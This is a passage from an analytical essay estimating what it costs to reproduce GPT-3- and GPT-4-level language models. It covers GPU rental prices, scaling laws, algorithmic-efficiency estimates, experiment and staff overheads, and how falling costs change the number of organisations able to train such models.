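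Scharre also expected a 10²⁶ FLOP run to stay in the tens of millions of dollars through the 2020s. To reach $30 million by early 2029, the October 2026 rent would have to fall by more than half every year. That seems implausibly fast for technical progress alone, but shrinking margins could account for much of the fall. An owner's cost of doing the run on Blackwell chips, as of July 2026, would have to fall by only 20–25% a year to reach the same figure, which is slower than the long-run trend.

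### Renters, owners and forecasters

The relevant figure for a renter is the current price of a contract they could sign. Better price-performance helps them only once it lowers rents. In October 2026, repeating GPT-4's compute on rented H100s cost about $40 million, regardless of what the owners had paid for the chips.

What a run costs a chip owner depends on what else the chips could be doing. GPT-4's compute takes 14.7 million H100-hours, which cost an owner about $21 million at $1.42 each, and this is the right figure for working out what a run cost after the fact. For deciding whether to do the run, the rent is a better guide if the owner could rent out the chips at $2.74 an hour, because using them would mean giving up $40 million in income. If the chips would otherwise stand idle, the additional cost would be little more than the electricity, or about $2 million.

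Renting chips makes more sense than buying them for a single rerun. Completing GPT-4's training computation in 95 days takes about 6,500 H100s, which would cost about $200 million to buy at the August 2025 price. Even at a rental price of $2.74 per chip-hour, a buyer would have to keep the chips busy for about 1.6 years before buying became cheaper than renting, ignoring interest and resale value. The purchase price is still useful for judging who could build their own cluster. Cottier and colleagues found that the upfront price for leading models was ten to a hundred times the amortized cost of the run.

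A forecaster needs the price-performance trend and a separate assumption about the margin. Over one or two years, the margin can easily matter more than the trend. A rising margin pushed the H100's rent up by about 60% in the year to October 2026, whereas a 2.1-year doubling time for price-performance implies a 28% fall. Over ten years, the same doubling time makes computation about 27 times cheaper to own. Even if a shortage then doubled rents, a renter who had started at a normal margin would pay about a fourteenth as much as before for the same computation.

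## From the same compute to the same capability

Matching GPT-3 or GPT-4 today does not require repeating the original computation, because researchers have found ways to reach the same performance with fewer operations. They disagree about how quickly the required compute falls, and the rate seems to depend partly on the size of the training run.

### GPT-3's performance for a third of the compute

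OpenAI put too much of GPT-3's compute into the size of the model and too little into text. This was in line with the scaling laws that Kaplan and colleagues had published in 2020, which favoured very large models. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the number of parameters (N) and the number of training tokens (D) should grow at the same rate. They also gave a formula for a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token:

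loss = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

The 1.69 is loss that no amount of training can remove. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third as the amount of text grows. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the formula gives 1.69 + 0.06 + 0.25 = 2.00, so most of the avoidable loss came from using too little text.

A model with 15 billion parameters trained on 1.17 trillion tokens has the same predicted loss as GPT-3, 1.69 + 0.14 + 0.17 = 2.00. Training it takes 6 × 15 billion × 1.17 trillion ≈ 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP, a third of GPT-3's compute. At the mid-October 2026 rental price, that would cost about $200,000 instead of $600,000. The developer would need four times as much text, but the model would be less than a tenth of GPT-3's size and much cheaper to run.

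In 2022 the start-up MosaicML offered to train a model of GPT-3's quality for less than $500,000, about a tenth of Li's $4.6 million estimate for the original. A sales offer is weak evidence on its own, but the saving is plausible. GPT-3's compute became about 2.7 times cheaper between mid-2020 and 2022, and a model that needed only a third of that compute would be about eight times cheaper in total. Meta's OPT-175B, which was the same size as GPT-3, cost about four times MosaicML's price in the same year.

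### Multiplying the two rates

The capability cost is the product of two quantities:

capability cost = FLOP needed for the performance × price per FLOP

The cost of reaching a fixed capability falls as a dollar buys more compute and as better algorithms need less compute for the same performance. These two yearly improvements multiply. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses rates of 1.5 times a year for compute per dollar and 3 times a year for algorithmic efficiency, which together divide the cost by 4.5 each year. At those rates, matching the result of a $1 million training run would cost about $49,000 two years later, compared with about $444,000 if only the hardware had improved.

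The same paper also multiplies by growth in spending, 2.5 times a year, to get roughly tenfold yearly growth in "effective compute". That figure describes the largest training runs. An estimate of the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability should exclude spending growth.

The price per FLOP rose by 61% in the year to October 2026. If the compute needed for the same capability fell to a third over that year, the cost of reaching that capability still fell by 46%, to 1.61 ÷ 3 = 0.54 times its earlier level. The cost would have risen only if algorithmic efficiency had improved by a factor of less than 1.61.

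### GPT-2 as a test case

GPT-2 has the best public record of the falling cost of reaching a given capability, because Karpathy and other programmers have kept retraining models to its level. *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100* (Karpathy, 2026) replaces the earlier guess of $100,000 for the original with a calculated $43,000, based on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips running for 168 hours at $8 per chip-hour.

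| Date | Hardware | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 32 TPU v3 chips | 168 | $43,000 |
| July 2024 | 8 H100s | 24 | $672 |
| October 2025 | 8 H100s | 12 | $288 |
| January 2026 | 8 H100s | 3.04 | $73 |
| March 4, 2026 | 8 H100s | 2.02 | $48 |
| March 14, 2026 | 8 H100s | 1.65 | $40 |

The 2024 figures come from Best of AI's *Let's reproduce GPT-2 (1.6B)* (2024), a summary of Karpathy's post. Willison's *nanochat* gives the time and hourly price for October 2025. The project page of Karpathy's *nanochat* (2025) lists the $48 run, and RepoPilot, a site that summarises code projects, lists the 1.65-hour record. The $40 cost for that record assumes the same price of $24 an hour for eight chips.

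Karpathy calculated that the cost fell about 600-fold between 2019 and January 2026, or 2.5-fold a year, and credited better chips, software, algorithms and data. The later rows show the gains made without better chips. Between July 2024 and March 2026, training time on the same chip fell by a factor of 14.5, or about fivefold a year.

Most of that gain seems to come from doing less arithmetic. At 40% utilization, eight H100s perform about 2.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP in 24 hours, while Karpathy puts the early 2026 run at about 4 × 10¹⁹, roughly a seventh as much. Switching to a better collection of training text also helped, cutting the time from 2.76 hours to 2.02.

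This rate is probably too high for larger models. The programmers were tuning for a single target, GPT-2's average score on 22 tests, and the 2024 starting point was not well tuned. Karpathy also found that some changes that helped a test model trained for five minutes did not help the full model.

### How fast the required compute falls

The estimate forecasters have used most comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They collected over 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard bodies of text and fitted a statistical model relating performance to compute and date. The compute needed to reach a fixed performance halved about every 8 months, a factor of 2.8 a year. The 90% interval for the halving time is 2 to 22 months, or a factor of 1.5 to 64 a year.

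Comparing individual models gives estimates of much faster progress. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* takes each level on an index of AI benchmarks, finds the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and fits a line through them. A weighted average of the lines gives a 60-fold yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given level, and the median gives a 16-fold fall.

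Drawing a trend line through only a few models can produce absurd results. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. At that pace, the improvement over a year would be 5¹², or more than 200 million times. The statistical approach treats all developers as equally good at a given date, but those with the most compute may also have the best methods, and correcting for this could make the rate much lower. Epoch AI's best guess for the rate, including all stages of training, is about 10 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50.

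Several other studies report figures of about 3 times a year, but they don't all measure the same thing. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the cost of using open models falls by a factor of three each year, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that this matches the training estimates only by coincidence, since the savings in using models come mostly from small models that learned from larger ones.

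### Gains that appear only at scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out which inventions produced the gain of about 22,000 times from 2012 to 2023 that Ho and colleagues had measured. They trained small models with and without improvements such as better optimizers and better ways of marking word positions. Most of the changes saved less than half the compute. All the changes together, including the switch to the Transformer (the design behind GPT-3 and nearly all later language models), gave a gain of 7.9 times, while multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7.

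The researchers then trained Transformers and LSTMs, an older design that processes text one token at a time, at a range of sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach one loss level and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

Extrapolated to a typical 2023 training budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their results account for a 3,360-fold gain since 2012. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers contributes a factor of 352, Hoffmann and colleagues' rebalancing of model size and training text contributes 3.7, and all other changes together contribute 2.6. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain may be 20-fold, which is less than hardware improved over a decade.

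GPT-3 was already a Transformer, so the factor of 352 does not apply to matching it. The remaining gains are 3.7 × 2.6, or about 10 times by 2023. Gundlach and colleagues note that the measured rate of improvement depends on the starting design. The advantage of the same series of modern models grows by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but does not grow when measured against ordinary Transformers.

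The study's weak point is its extrapolation. Its largest model had 29 million parameters, and small errors in the measured trend become large when the trend is extended to compute budgets thousands of times bigger. The study also didn't test improvements in training data.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Patel and Han, 2026) paired a public model design from each year between 2019 and 2025 with the public text collections of those years, and trained the combinations with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. At that budget, newer data cut the compute needed for a given benchmark score 12-fold, and newer model designs cut it 3.7-fold. The overall gain was 1.57-fold a year.

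This fits with Gundlach and colleagues' results better than it first appears. The comparison begins with GPT-2, after the switch to Transformers, so its starting point already includes the largest architectural gain. Patel and Han also say that their runs were too small to show many of the benefits of newer designs, which often come from keeping very large runs stable. Data quality may matter less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text.

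Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, found a similar split between methods. In their small models, methods that work at any size gave a combined gain of up to 3.5 times, while methods designed for large models didn't help or made performance worse. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, estimates the gains from methods designed for large models at 10 to 50 times or more, for developers with enough compute to use them.

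### What this means for a small developer

If efficiency improves quickly at every scale, a small developer can wait for the cost of matching a given capability to fall. If efficiency tripled each year and rental prices stayed constant, the $200,000 run that matches GPT-3 would cost about $22,000 two years later.

If the gains depend on scale, waiting helps less with small runs, but a small run in these experiments means about 10¹⁹ FLOP, which takes about seven H100-hours and costs under $20. Matching GPT-3 takes around 10²³ FLOP, well above the 2023 budget at which Gundlach and colleagues find large gains. Someone who can spend $200,000 on a run can therefore use most of the published methods. Finding new methods is harder, because one that helps only in large runs may look useless in cheap tests.

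*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that this bias towards scale partly results from what developers work on. Researchers with a fixed amount of compute might find better ways to use small runs, as academic labs already do to some extent. The GPT-2 record shows how much such work can achieve on a narrow target.

If better data is the main cause, small developers benefit from public text collections but not from data that large companies buy or make for themselves. Beren (2025) notes in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that two data-labelling companies, Scale AI and Surge AI, each had revenue of about $1 billion, apparently mostly from big AI labs.

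The estimates differ enough to change the answer for 2026. The table applies each rate to the year when H100 rents rose 61%. None of the estimates covers that year, so the last column is only an illustration.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Capability cost, October 2025 to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, small runs | 1.57 times | 3% higher |
| Gundlach and colleagues, extrapolated to large runs | 2.1 times | 23% lower |
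| Ho and colleagues | 2.8 times | 43% lower |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 times | 84% lower |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60 times | 97% lower |

The highest rates are hard to reconcile with one large set of benchmark results. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimated the best scores that models reach at each level of initial training compute, using about 7,000 saved versions of models from 2022 to 2026. On four of six tasks, a limit fitted to older models still described newer ones well. The limit kept rising only in mathematical reasoning. So for many abilities, initial training compute still seems to limit what a developer can achieve, even with the most recent methods.

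### Scharre's projection for GPT-4

Scharre projected in 2024 that the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4 would fall from $50 million in 2022 to $4 million in 2024 and $250,000 in 2026. The projection combines the 2.1-year doubling time for price-performance with an 8.4-month halving time for the compute needed. Over two years, the reduction in compute divides the cost by 7.2, to about $7million, and better price-performance divides it by another 1.9, to just under $4 million. Applying both reductions again gives the 2026 figure.

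DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, is a good test of the first date. Sanderson and colleagues report that its training took 2.788 million hours on H800s, versions of the H100 with slower connections that NVIDIA made to comply with US export rules. Meta used 30.84 million H100-hours, 11 times as many, to train Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well as DeepSeek-V3 or worse. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figures, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of a sparser model, FP8 arithmetic and other changes.

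At $2 per GPU-hour, DeepSeek-V3's run would have cost about $5.6 million, compared with $29 million for repeating GPT-4's compute. DeepSeek-V3 was close to the best models almost two years after GPT-4's release, so it was probably better than the original GPT-4, and matching GPT-4 exactly would have cost less. Scharre's figure of $4 million for 2024 was therefore about right.

Scharre's figure for 2026 was too low for renters. His $250,000, in 2022 dollars, is about $285,000 after inflation. In mid-October 2026 that would rent about 104,000 H100-hours, enough for 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, less than half of GPT-3's compute. Even if efficiency had improved as Scharre assumed, GPT-4's performance would have taken 4 × 10²³ FLOP and cost about $760,000. Without the 61% rise in rents over the previous year, it would have cost about $470,000. The rest of the difference arose because, before that rise, the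 rental price of computation had not fallen as fast as Scharre assumed.

Whether efficiency improved that fast depends on what counts as matching GPT-4. The best candidate is gpt-oss-20b, a small open model OpenAI released in 2025. Epoch AI reports that it used about the same training compute as GPT-3 but did much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and infers an efficiency gain of 2 to 5 times a year. Compounded over five years, that gain makes gpt-oss-20b equivalent to an older GPT model trained with roughly 30 to 3,000 times GPT-3's compute. GPT-4 used about 67 times as much as GPT-3, so gpt-oss-20b was probably near or above GPT-4's level on this exam.

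Repeating gpt-oss-20b's training compute would have cost about $375,000 in October 2025 and $600,000 a year later. On this one exam, efficiency improved at least as fast as Scharre assumed. It is much less clear that the model matches GPT-4 in general. OpenAI also had far larger models available to help train it, and their compute is not in the total.

### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation means training a small model to imitate a larger one, the "teacher". It can save a lot of compute because the teacher's answers are more useful to learn from than ordinary text. In an early case that Epoch AI describes, DistilBERT kept 97% of the abilities of BERT, an older language model, with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the original training compute.

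The saving depends on someone else having already trained the teacher. Including BERT's own training, producing DistilBERT took 103% of BERT's compute. A follower pays for only the 3%, plus the cost of generating the teacher's answers. Distillation therefore makes an existing level of capability cheaper to copy but does little to help a developer surpass the best available teacher.

Published estimates of training compute usually leave out the compute used for the teacher model and for generating any artificial training text. This inflates measured efficiency gains, especially in comparisons between a leading model and later, smaller ones. The lower estimate may still be the relevant one for a small developer if a suitable teacher is available.

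### Later training and longer answers

Most of the evidence on efficiency is about pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers get a growing share of their gains from post-training, which includes rewarding the model for solving problems correctly. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* says GPT-5 needed less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model.

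Post-training also produced reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. Epoch AI estimates that the gain from early reasoning models on some science and mathematics benchmarks was equivalent to using about 10 times the training compute. These models cost more to use because every answer takes more computation. Longer reasoning also has diminishing returns, since on several benchmarks each further rise of the same size in score required multiplying the length of the reasoning.

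Some developers make the opposite trade by training a small model on far more text than Hoffmann and colleagues' formula recommends, because a small model is cheaper to run. Patel and Han say leading models may exceed the recommended amount by up to 100 times. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that using 10 to 100 times as much compute for training can cut the compute for each answer about tenfold.

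Two models with equal scores can therefore cost very different amounts to train. A university that needs a few thousand answers for a study could spend less on training and accept slow, expensive reasoning, while a company with millions of users would usually do better to pay for more training.

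## What the rental bill leaves out

Besides paying for the final run, an organisation repeating it has to find the chips in one place, hire people who can operate them, pay for experiments and mistakes, and assemble the training text. A typical allowance for experiments alone raises the October 2026 cost of GPT-4's compute from $40 million to about $88 million.

### Getting the chips

Repeating GPT-4's training compute in 90 days takes about 6,800 H100s. The chips have to share one fast network because they work in sync. Providers do not offer clusters of this size at the hourly rates they advertise for single chips.

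Most large neoclouds want a commitment of at least a year and prefer two or three, according to SemiAnalysis. At the March 2026 contract price of $2.35 per GPU-hour, renting 6,800 H100s for a year would cost $140 million, but the run would use only about $35 million worth of that time. Customers usually pay a quarter in advance, so the first payment would be as large as the cost of the run.

A renter with no other use for the chips could take about 1,700 of them for the full year. That would keep the total at $35 million, but the run would last four times as long. Some renters also sublet parts of their clusters to recover the cost of unused time.

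In March 2026, during the shortage, even a renter who accepted these terms might not have found the chips. SemiAnalysis tried to find clusters of 64 H100s or H200s, less than 1% of what the GPT-4 run needs. Half the providers it asked had sold out, most expected no chips of that generation to come off contract, and new capacity would not be available until late summer at the earliest. Providers could choose when contracts started and ended. Some customers signing for more than four years agreed to pay over 20% in advance, which had been unusual for such long deals. Reports of unsold servers in late November suggest that terms may have improved since March.

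Large clusters were hard to find even before the shortage peaked. Arcee AI, an American start-up, trained its Trinity Large model on 2,048 B300s and released it in January 2026. The company's chief technology officer, Lucas Atkins, told Interconnects that getting this cluster took "quite a while", whereas 512 older chips for two smaller models had been easier to find.

Trinity Large uses 13 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token, and Arcee trained it on 17 trillion tokens. By the 6 × N × D rule, that is about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly four times GPT-3's training compute but only 6% of GPT-4's. Getting access to a large cluster can therefore be a problem even for training runs much smaller than GPT-4's.

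### How skill replaces compute

In 2022, replicating GPT-3 probably required a total compute budget of about $2 million at a leading AI lab, with a 90% interval of $0.5 million to $5 million. Four people with two years of combined full-time experience in training billion-parameter models would have needed about $10 million, with an interval of $3 million to $30 million. These estimates come from a simple formula:

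compute budget = cost at peak speed × development multiple × price factor ÷ utilization

The cost at peak speed, about $820,000, is what GPT-3's compute would cost on A100s at Google's on-demand price if the chips were never idle. The development multiple is total compute, including tests and failed runs, divided by the compute of the final run. The price factor is the share of the on-demand price that the organisation pays.

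| Team | Development multiple | Utilization | Price factor | Compute budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading lab that owns its chips | 2 | 50% | 0.30 | $1.0 million |
| Start-up with four experienced engineers | 4 | 40% | 0.35 | $2.9 million |
| Four people with little experience | 5 | 30% | 0.63 | $8.6 million |

The least experienced team needs almost nine times the leading lab's budget. Skill accounts for a factor of about 4.2, since experts run fewer tests and keep their chips busier. The remaining factor of 2.1 reflects money more than skill, because the leading lab pays less for its chips.

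The inputs are largely one researcher's judgement from a handful of projects, but Meta's OPT-175B gives them some support. According to Cottier and colleagues, its developers put the total cost at roughly twice the $1.98 million cost of the final run. That total, about $4 million, is inside the interval for a leading lab.

Arcee's run shows how much compute a team can use on its first attempt at this scale. VentureBeat reported that training took 33 days, or 1.6 million GPU-hours on 2,048 chips. At 40% utilization, the same training computation would have taken about 410,000 GPU-hours, so average utilization was only about 10%, even lower than the 14% for Reflection's Beam.

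Inexperience was probably only part of the reason, because Trinity Large is a very sparse model and the B300 was new. Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026), in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, describe trying test versions of PyTorch, the software underneath their training code, to find one that ran well on the chip. A later version made training about 5% faster. Arcee also decided against FP8 because the run already used many untried methods, and adding another would have made faults harder to trace. A more experienced team might have accepted that risk and saved chip time.

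### Free software and AI agents

Open-source software has made training large models possible for much smaller teams. BLOOM, a 2022 open model the size of GPT-3, took dozens of contributors a year to prepare. In *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), Hugging Face, the AI company that launched the project, says it now thinks two or three people with enough compute could do the initial training of a model like Llama 3. It adds that work on images, more languages or post-training would take a few more people.

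These teams can start from free programs that split a model's training across many chips. Megatron-LM has the longest track record with large models, but its core is about 93,000 lines of code and Hugging Face considers it hard for beginners. The newer TorchTitan has a core of about 7,000 lines, which makes it easier for a small team to understand and change.

Arcee started from TorchTitan but still had to modify it heavily. Its team spent about two months choosing the model's design before working out how to implement it. Thirteen people worked on the model every day, even though one partner company prepared the data and another managed the clusters. That is far more than two or three people, but the thirteen also handled post-training and had never trained anything nearly as large.

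Post-training a small model now takes very few people. Pluralis' *From Base to Reasoning Model* describes how one researcher reproduced the main stages within weeks, using a single machine and a published recipe. This is a company's account of its own work, and it leaves out the much more expensive initial training.

There is much less evidence about AI coding agents. They can write and debug training code, so they probably reduce the number of engineers a project needs, but it is unclear by how much. The Rundown AI argues that a smaller organisation would still have to develop ways of working with agents, pay for repeated runs and provide enough human supervision to get useful experiments. Agents also use compute, and paying for it offsets part of any saving on salaries.

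### Experiments and failed runs

Cottier and colleagues use a median development multiple of 2.2, with a range of 1.2 to 4. Their evidence comes from a few cases. The smaller versions of GPT-3 add at least 14% to the compute of the main run, not counting failures. About 63% of BLOOM's compute went into smaller models, which implies a multiple of 2.7.

A more detailed account exists for SmolLM3, a small model that Hugging Face released in 2025. It has 3 billion parameters and was trained on 11 trillion tokens, so its training compute was almost two thirds of GPT-3's.

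| Stage of SmolLM3 | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Main run | 276,480 |
| Experiments before and during training | 115,200 |
| Restart and debugging | 46,080 |
| Total | 437,760 |

The total is 1.6 times the main run. Hugging Face ran more than 100 experiments, most of them to test one change at a time, and had already trained two earlier generations of the model.

The rerun cost formula would have underestimated this project by even more. At 40% utilization, an H100 cluster could do SmolLM3's training arithmetic in about 139,000 GPU-hours, less than a third of what the project used. If a GPT-3 rerun exceeded its estimate by the same factor, it would cost about $1.9 million in October 2026 instead of $600,000.

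Some of the worst faults appear late in training. Hugging Face restarted SmolLM3 after a trillion tokens because of a bug in the code that splits the model across chips. Trinity Large trained stably at first but became unstable after about a trillion tokens, when the mechanism that assigns tokens to experts began to fail. Short, cheap tests had missed both problems, so a budget needs to allow for at least one expensive, unexpected fault.

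Company accounts show much higher ratios. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares the estimated cost of released models' final runs with total spending on R&D compute. Final runs made up 9.6% of the total at OpenAI in 2024, 22.6% at the Chinese company MiniMax and 12.3% at its competitor Z.ai.

The next table applies each ratio to the $40 million rerun cost of GPT-4's compute in mid-October 2026.

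| Source of the ratio | Total ÷ final run | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Cottier and colleagues, low | 1.2 | $48 million |
| SmolLM3 | 1.6 | $63 million |
| Cottier and colleagues, median | 2.2 | $88 million |
| Cottier and colleagues, high | 4 | $160 million |
| MiniMax, whole company | 4.4 | $180 million |
| Z.ai, whole company | 8.1 | $330 million |
| OpenAI, whole company | 10.4 | $420 million |

The company ratios are too high for a single model because they include basic research, unreleased models and work on later ones. OpenAI's ratio is also uncertain because Epoch AI based its $5 billion total on press reports of investor documents that included projections for the last quarter, and had to guess how many years OpenAI had spread its research costs over.

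An organisation copying an older model should need fewer experiments than the original developer, because it already knows what worked. Denain and Wu looked for this effect and found only weak signs of it. MiniMax and Z.ai both trail the leading companies. MiniMax spends a larger share on final runs than OpenAI does, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. Excluding MiniMax's video models lowers its share to about 12%, though that figure is probably too low because the total still includes research spending on those models.

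How much a follower can skip depends on what the original developer published. For GPT-3, whose design is public, a multiple below 2 seems realistic for a competent team. A team aiming for GPT-4's level would have to borrow a design from a later open model or develop its own, so the median of 2.2 is a more sensible starting point.

### Training text

Public data sets are easily large enough to supply GPT-3's 300 billion tokens, or the 1.2 trillion that the smaller, more efficient version needs. SmolLM3's 11 trillion tokens all came from public sources, and Hugging Face reports using no commercially licensed text, user data or other private data.

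The amount of text needed to reach GPT-4's level is harder to judge. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, GPT-4's compute would train a model of about 160 billion parameters on roughly 21 trillion tokens, almost twice as many as SmolLM3 used. A team could use a larger model and less text, or repeat some of the text, but training would be somewhat less efficient.

Arcee's partner DatologyAI assembled 20 trillion tokens for Trinity Large, so a small company can obtain that much text. But more than 8 trillion of those tokens were synthetic. Sirovatka and colleagues explain that DatologyAI selected good web pages and code files and had language models rewrite them, for example as questions and answers.

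Generating synthetic text adds to the compute bill. A model with 8 billion parameters, an illustrative size, would need about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP to write 8 trillion tokens, or 40% of GPT-3's training compute. The rental cost would be more than 40% of GPT-3's, because chips usually reach lower utilization when generating text than when training.

Developers need good training text as well as enough of it. Nathan Lambert, who interviewed Arcee for Interconnects, said that another developer could download the best fully open data set but would probably get a slightly worse model. The right mixture isn't obvious either. Hugging Face notes that scientific papers, which seem like ideal material, can make small models worse, probably because the writing is so specialised. Teams learn this by running more experiments. Cottier and colleagues leave the cost of acquiring data out of their estimates.

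### Which costs follow the rental price

The final run, the experiments, the restarts and the synthetic text all use chips, so their cost changes with chip rents, while the cost of salaries and licensed data does not. The rough budgets in the table assume a development multiple of 2.2 and free public data. They also assume four people for GPT-3 and thirteen for GPT-4, each working for six months at the median yearly pay of $330,000 that Cottier and colleagues use.

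| Cost | GPT-3, October 2025 | GPT-3, October 2026 | GPT-4, October 2025 | GPT-4, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final run | $0.4 million | $0.6 million | $25 million | $40 million |
| Experiments and failed runs | $0.5 million | $0.7 million | $30 million | $48 million |
| Staff | $0.7 million | $0.7 million | $2 million | $2 million |
| Total | $1.5 million | $2.0 million | $57 million | $90 million |

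If rents halved from their October 2026 level, the GPT-4 budget would fall by almost half but the GPT-3 budget by only a third. At GPT-3's scale, staff already cost about as much as the final run, so lower rents reduce the budget less than they used to.

Thirteen people may be too few to rerun GPT-4's training, since Arcee's team of that size handled a run with only 6% as much compute. OpenAI listed 284 contributors to GPT-4, many of them probably part-time. Across GPT-4 and three other well-known models, staff costs, including company shares, made up 29–49% of development costs. A team like OpenAI's would cost tens of millions of dollars, and a fall in compute rental prices would then make less difference to the total.

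Arcee spent $20 million over six months on four models, including salaries, data and storage as well as compute, though VentureBeat presents that figure as the cost of the Trinity Large run alone. At an illustrative $4 per chip-hour, that run would have cost about $6.5 million, or a third of the total. The company had raised just under $50 million altogether, so it could not have paid for many failures.

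Chips tend to be harder to get when rents rise. In early 2026, the shortage that raised the hourly price also led to longer commitments, larger advance payments and months of waiting. The rise in H100 contract prices therefore understates how much harder it became for a new organisation to start a large run.

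## How many actors can reach a given level

In 2020 only a few large companies could have trained a model like GPT-3, and by 2025 probably dozens of organisations could. Cheaper compute can explain much of that growth. But the number of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, about half of GPT-4's compute, rose sixfold in 2024 mainly because developers were spending more.

### Turning a cost into a number of organisations

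Many organisations could spend $100,000 on a training run and very few could spend $100 million. A simple way to describe such unequal budgets is a power law. If N(c) is the number of organisations able to spend at least c dollars, then:

N(c) = A ÷ cᵃ

A sets the overall number, and the exponent a sets how quickly the number falls as the cost rises. If the cost of a run falls by a factor of k, the number able to pay for it becomes:

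N(c ÷ k) = A × kᵃ ÷ cᵃ = kᵃ × N(c)

Suppose 20 organisations can afford a $40 million run, and its cost falls to $10 million, so k = 4. The number that can afford it rises to 80 if a = 1, or 320 if a = 2.

The table applies the formula to cost changes from earlier sections. It is an illustration, because no one has measured the exponent for AI training budgets.

| Change in cost | k | Number able to pay, a = 1 | Number able to pay, a = 2 |
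|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's compute, mid-2020 to October 2025 | 9.3 | 9.3 times as many | 86 times as many |
| GPT-3's compute, mid-2020 to October 2026 | 5.8 | 5.8 times as many | 34 times as many |
| Same compute, October 2025 to October 2026 | 0.62 | 38% fewer | 61% fewer |
| Same capability, October 2025 to October 2026 | 1.7 | 1.7 times as many | 3 times as many |

The last row assumes that the compute needed for a given performance fell by a factor of 2.8 over the year, the rate that Ho and colleagues estimated.

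Both exponents are plausible. Company sizes roughly follow a power law with an exponent near 1. One researcher guessed in December 2022 that a threefold cut in the cost of matching GPT-3 would let about ten times as many organisations do it, which implies an exponent of about 2.1.

The formula counts organisations that could pay, even if they have no reason to train a model or lack the staff to do it. It also assumes that budgets stay constant. If every budget grows by a factor of g, the number able to pay grows by a factor of (k × g)ᵃ, so a rising count alone doesn't show whether compute became cheaper or budgets grew.

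### The access effect and the performance effect

Falling costs help large developers as well as small ones. Pilz and colleagues show this by combining price-performance and algorithmic efficiency into compute efficiency, which determines how good a model a given investment can produce.

When compute efficiency improves, a given level of performance costs less, so more organisations can reach it (the access effect). A given budget also buys better performance (the performance effect).

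For example, suppose the cost of training a given model falls by a factor of 4.5 in a year. A model that cost $45 million to train now costs $10 million, which smaller developers can afford. But if the leading developer spends $45 million again, it gets a model that would have cost about $200 million the year before, so it stays ahead of them.

Pilz and colleagues consider a large developer, a mid-sized company and an individual as compute efficiency rises. The large developer is the first to reach the level of performance at which a model gains a particular ability, followed by the company and then the individual. By the time the individual reaches that level, the large developer is far beyond it. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz call the time between the first developer's discovery of an ability and its spread to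 many others a critical period. This is how long governments have to prepare if the ability is dangerous.

The lead can disappear where performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget improves accuracy very little on that task. But in competitive fields such as financial trading, even a tiny lead can be worth a lot.

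The basic model makes three assumptions, and Pilz and colleagues discuss what happens without each of them:

- Budgets stay constant. In fact AI companies' investment rose about thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, mostly at the largest developers, which widened their lead.
- Everyone benefits equally from better chips and methods. Leading developers now keep many methods secret, and some design their own chips, so they improve faster than others.
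- Developers can use only models they have trained themselves. Paid access and downloadable models let others use an ability long before they could afford to train it.

The 2026 rise in chip rental prices also affected organisations unequally. It hardly affected companies that already owned their chips, but organisations that rented had to pay more for the same compute, so fewer of them could reach a given level unless better methods made up for the increase.

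### Whether small budgets catch up

Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson of MIT argue in their working paper, *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, that the leaders' advantage will eventually shrink even if their budgets keep growing. They compare a developer that always spends $1,000 on training with one that starts at $1,000 and spends 3.6 times as much each year. The gap between the two models first widens and then narrows, because each further increase in compute improves a model by less. A 2026 research brief from MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy summarises the paper.

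According to Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for a model's loss (its error in predicting text), each tenfold increase in compute cuts the avoidable part of the loss by about 30%, if the developer divides the compute in the best way between model size and training text. A tenfold increase therefore removes about 30 points from an avoidable loss of 100, but only about 3 points from an avoidable loss of 10.

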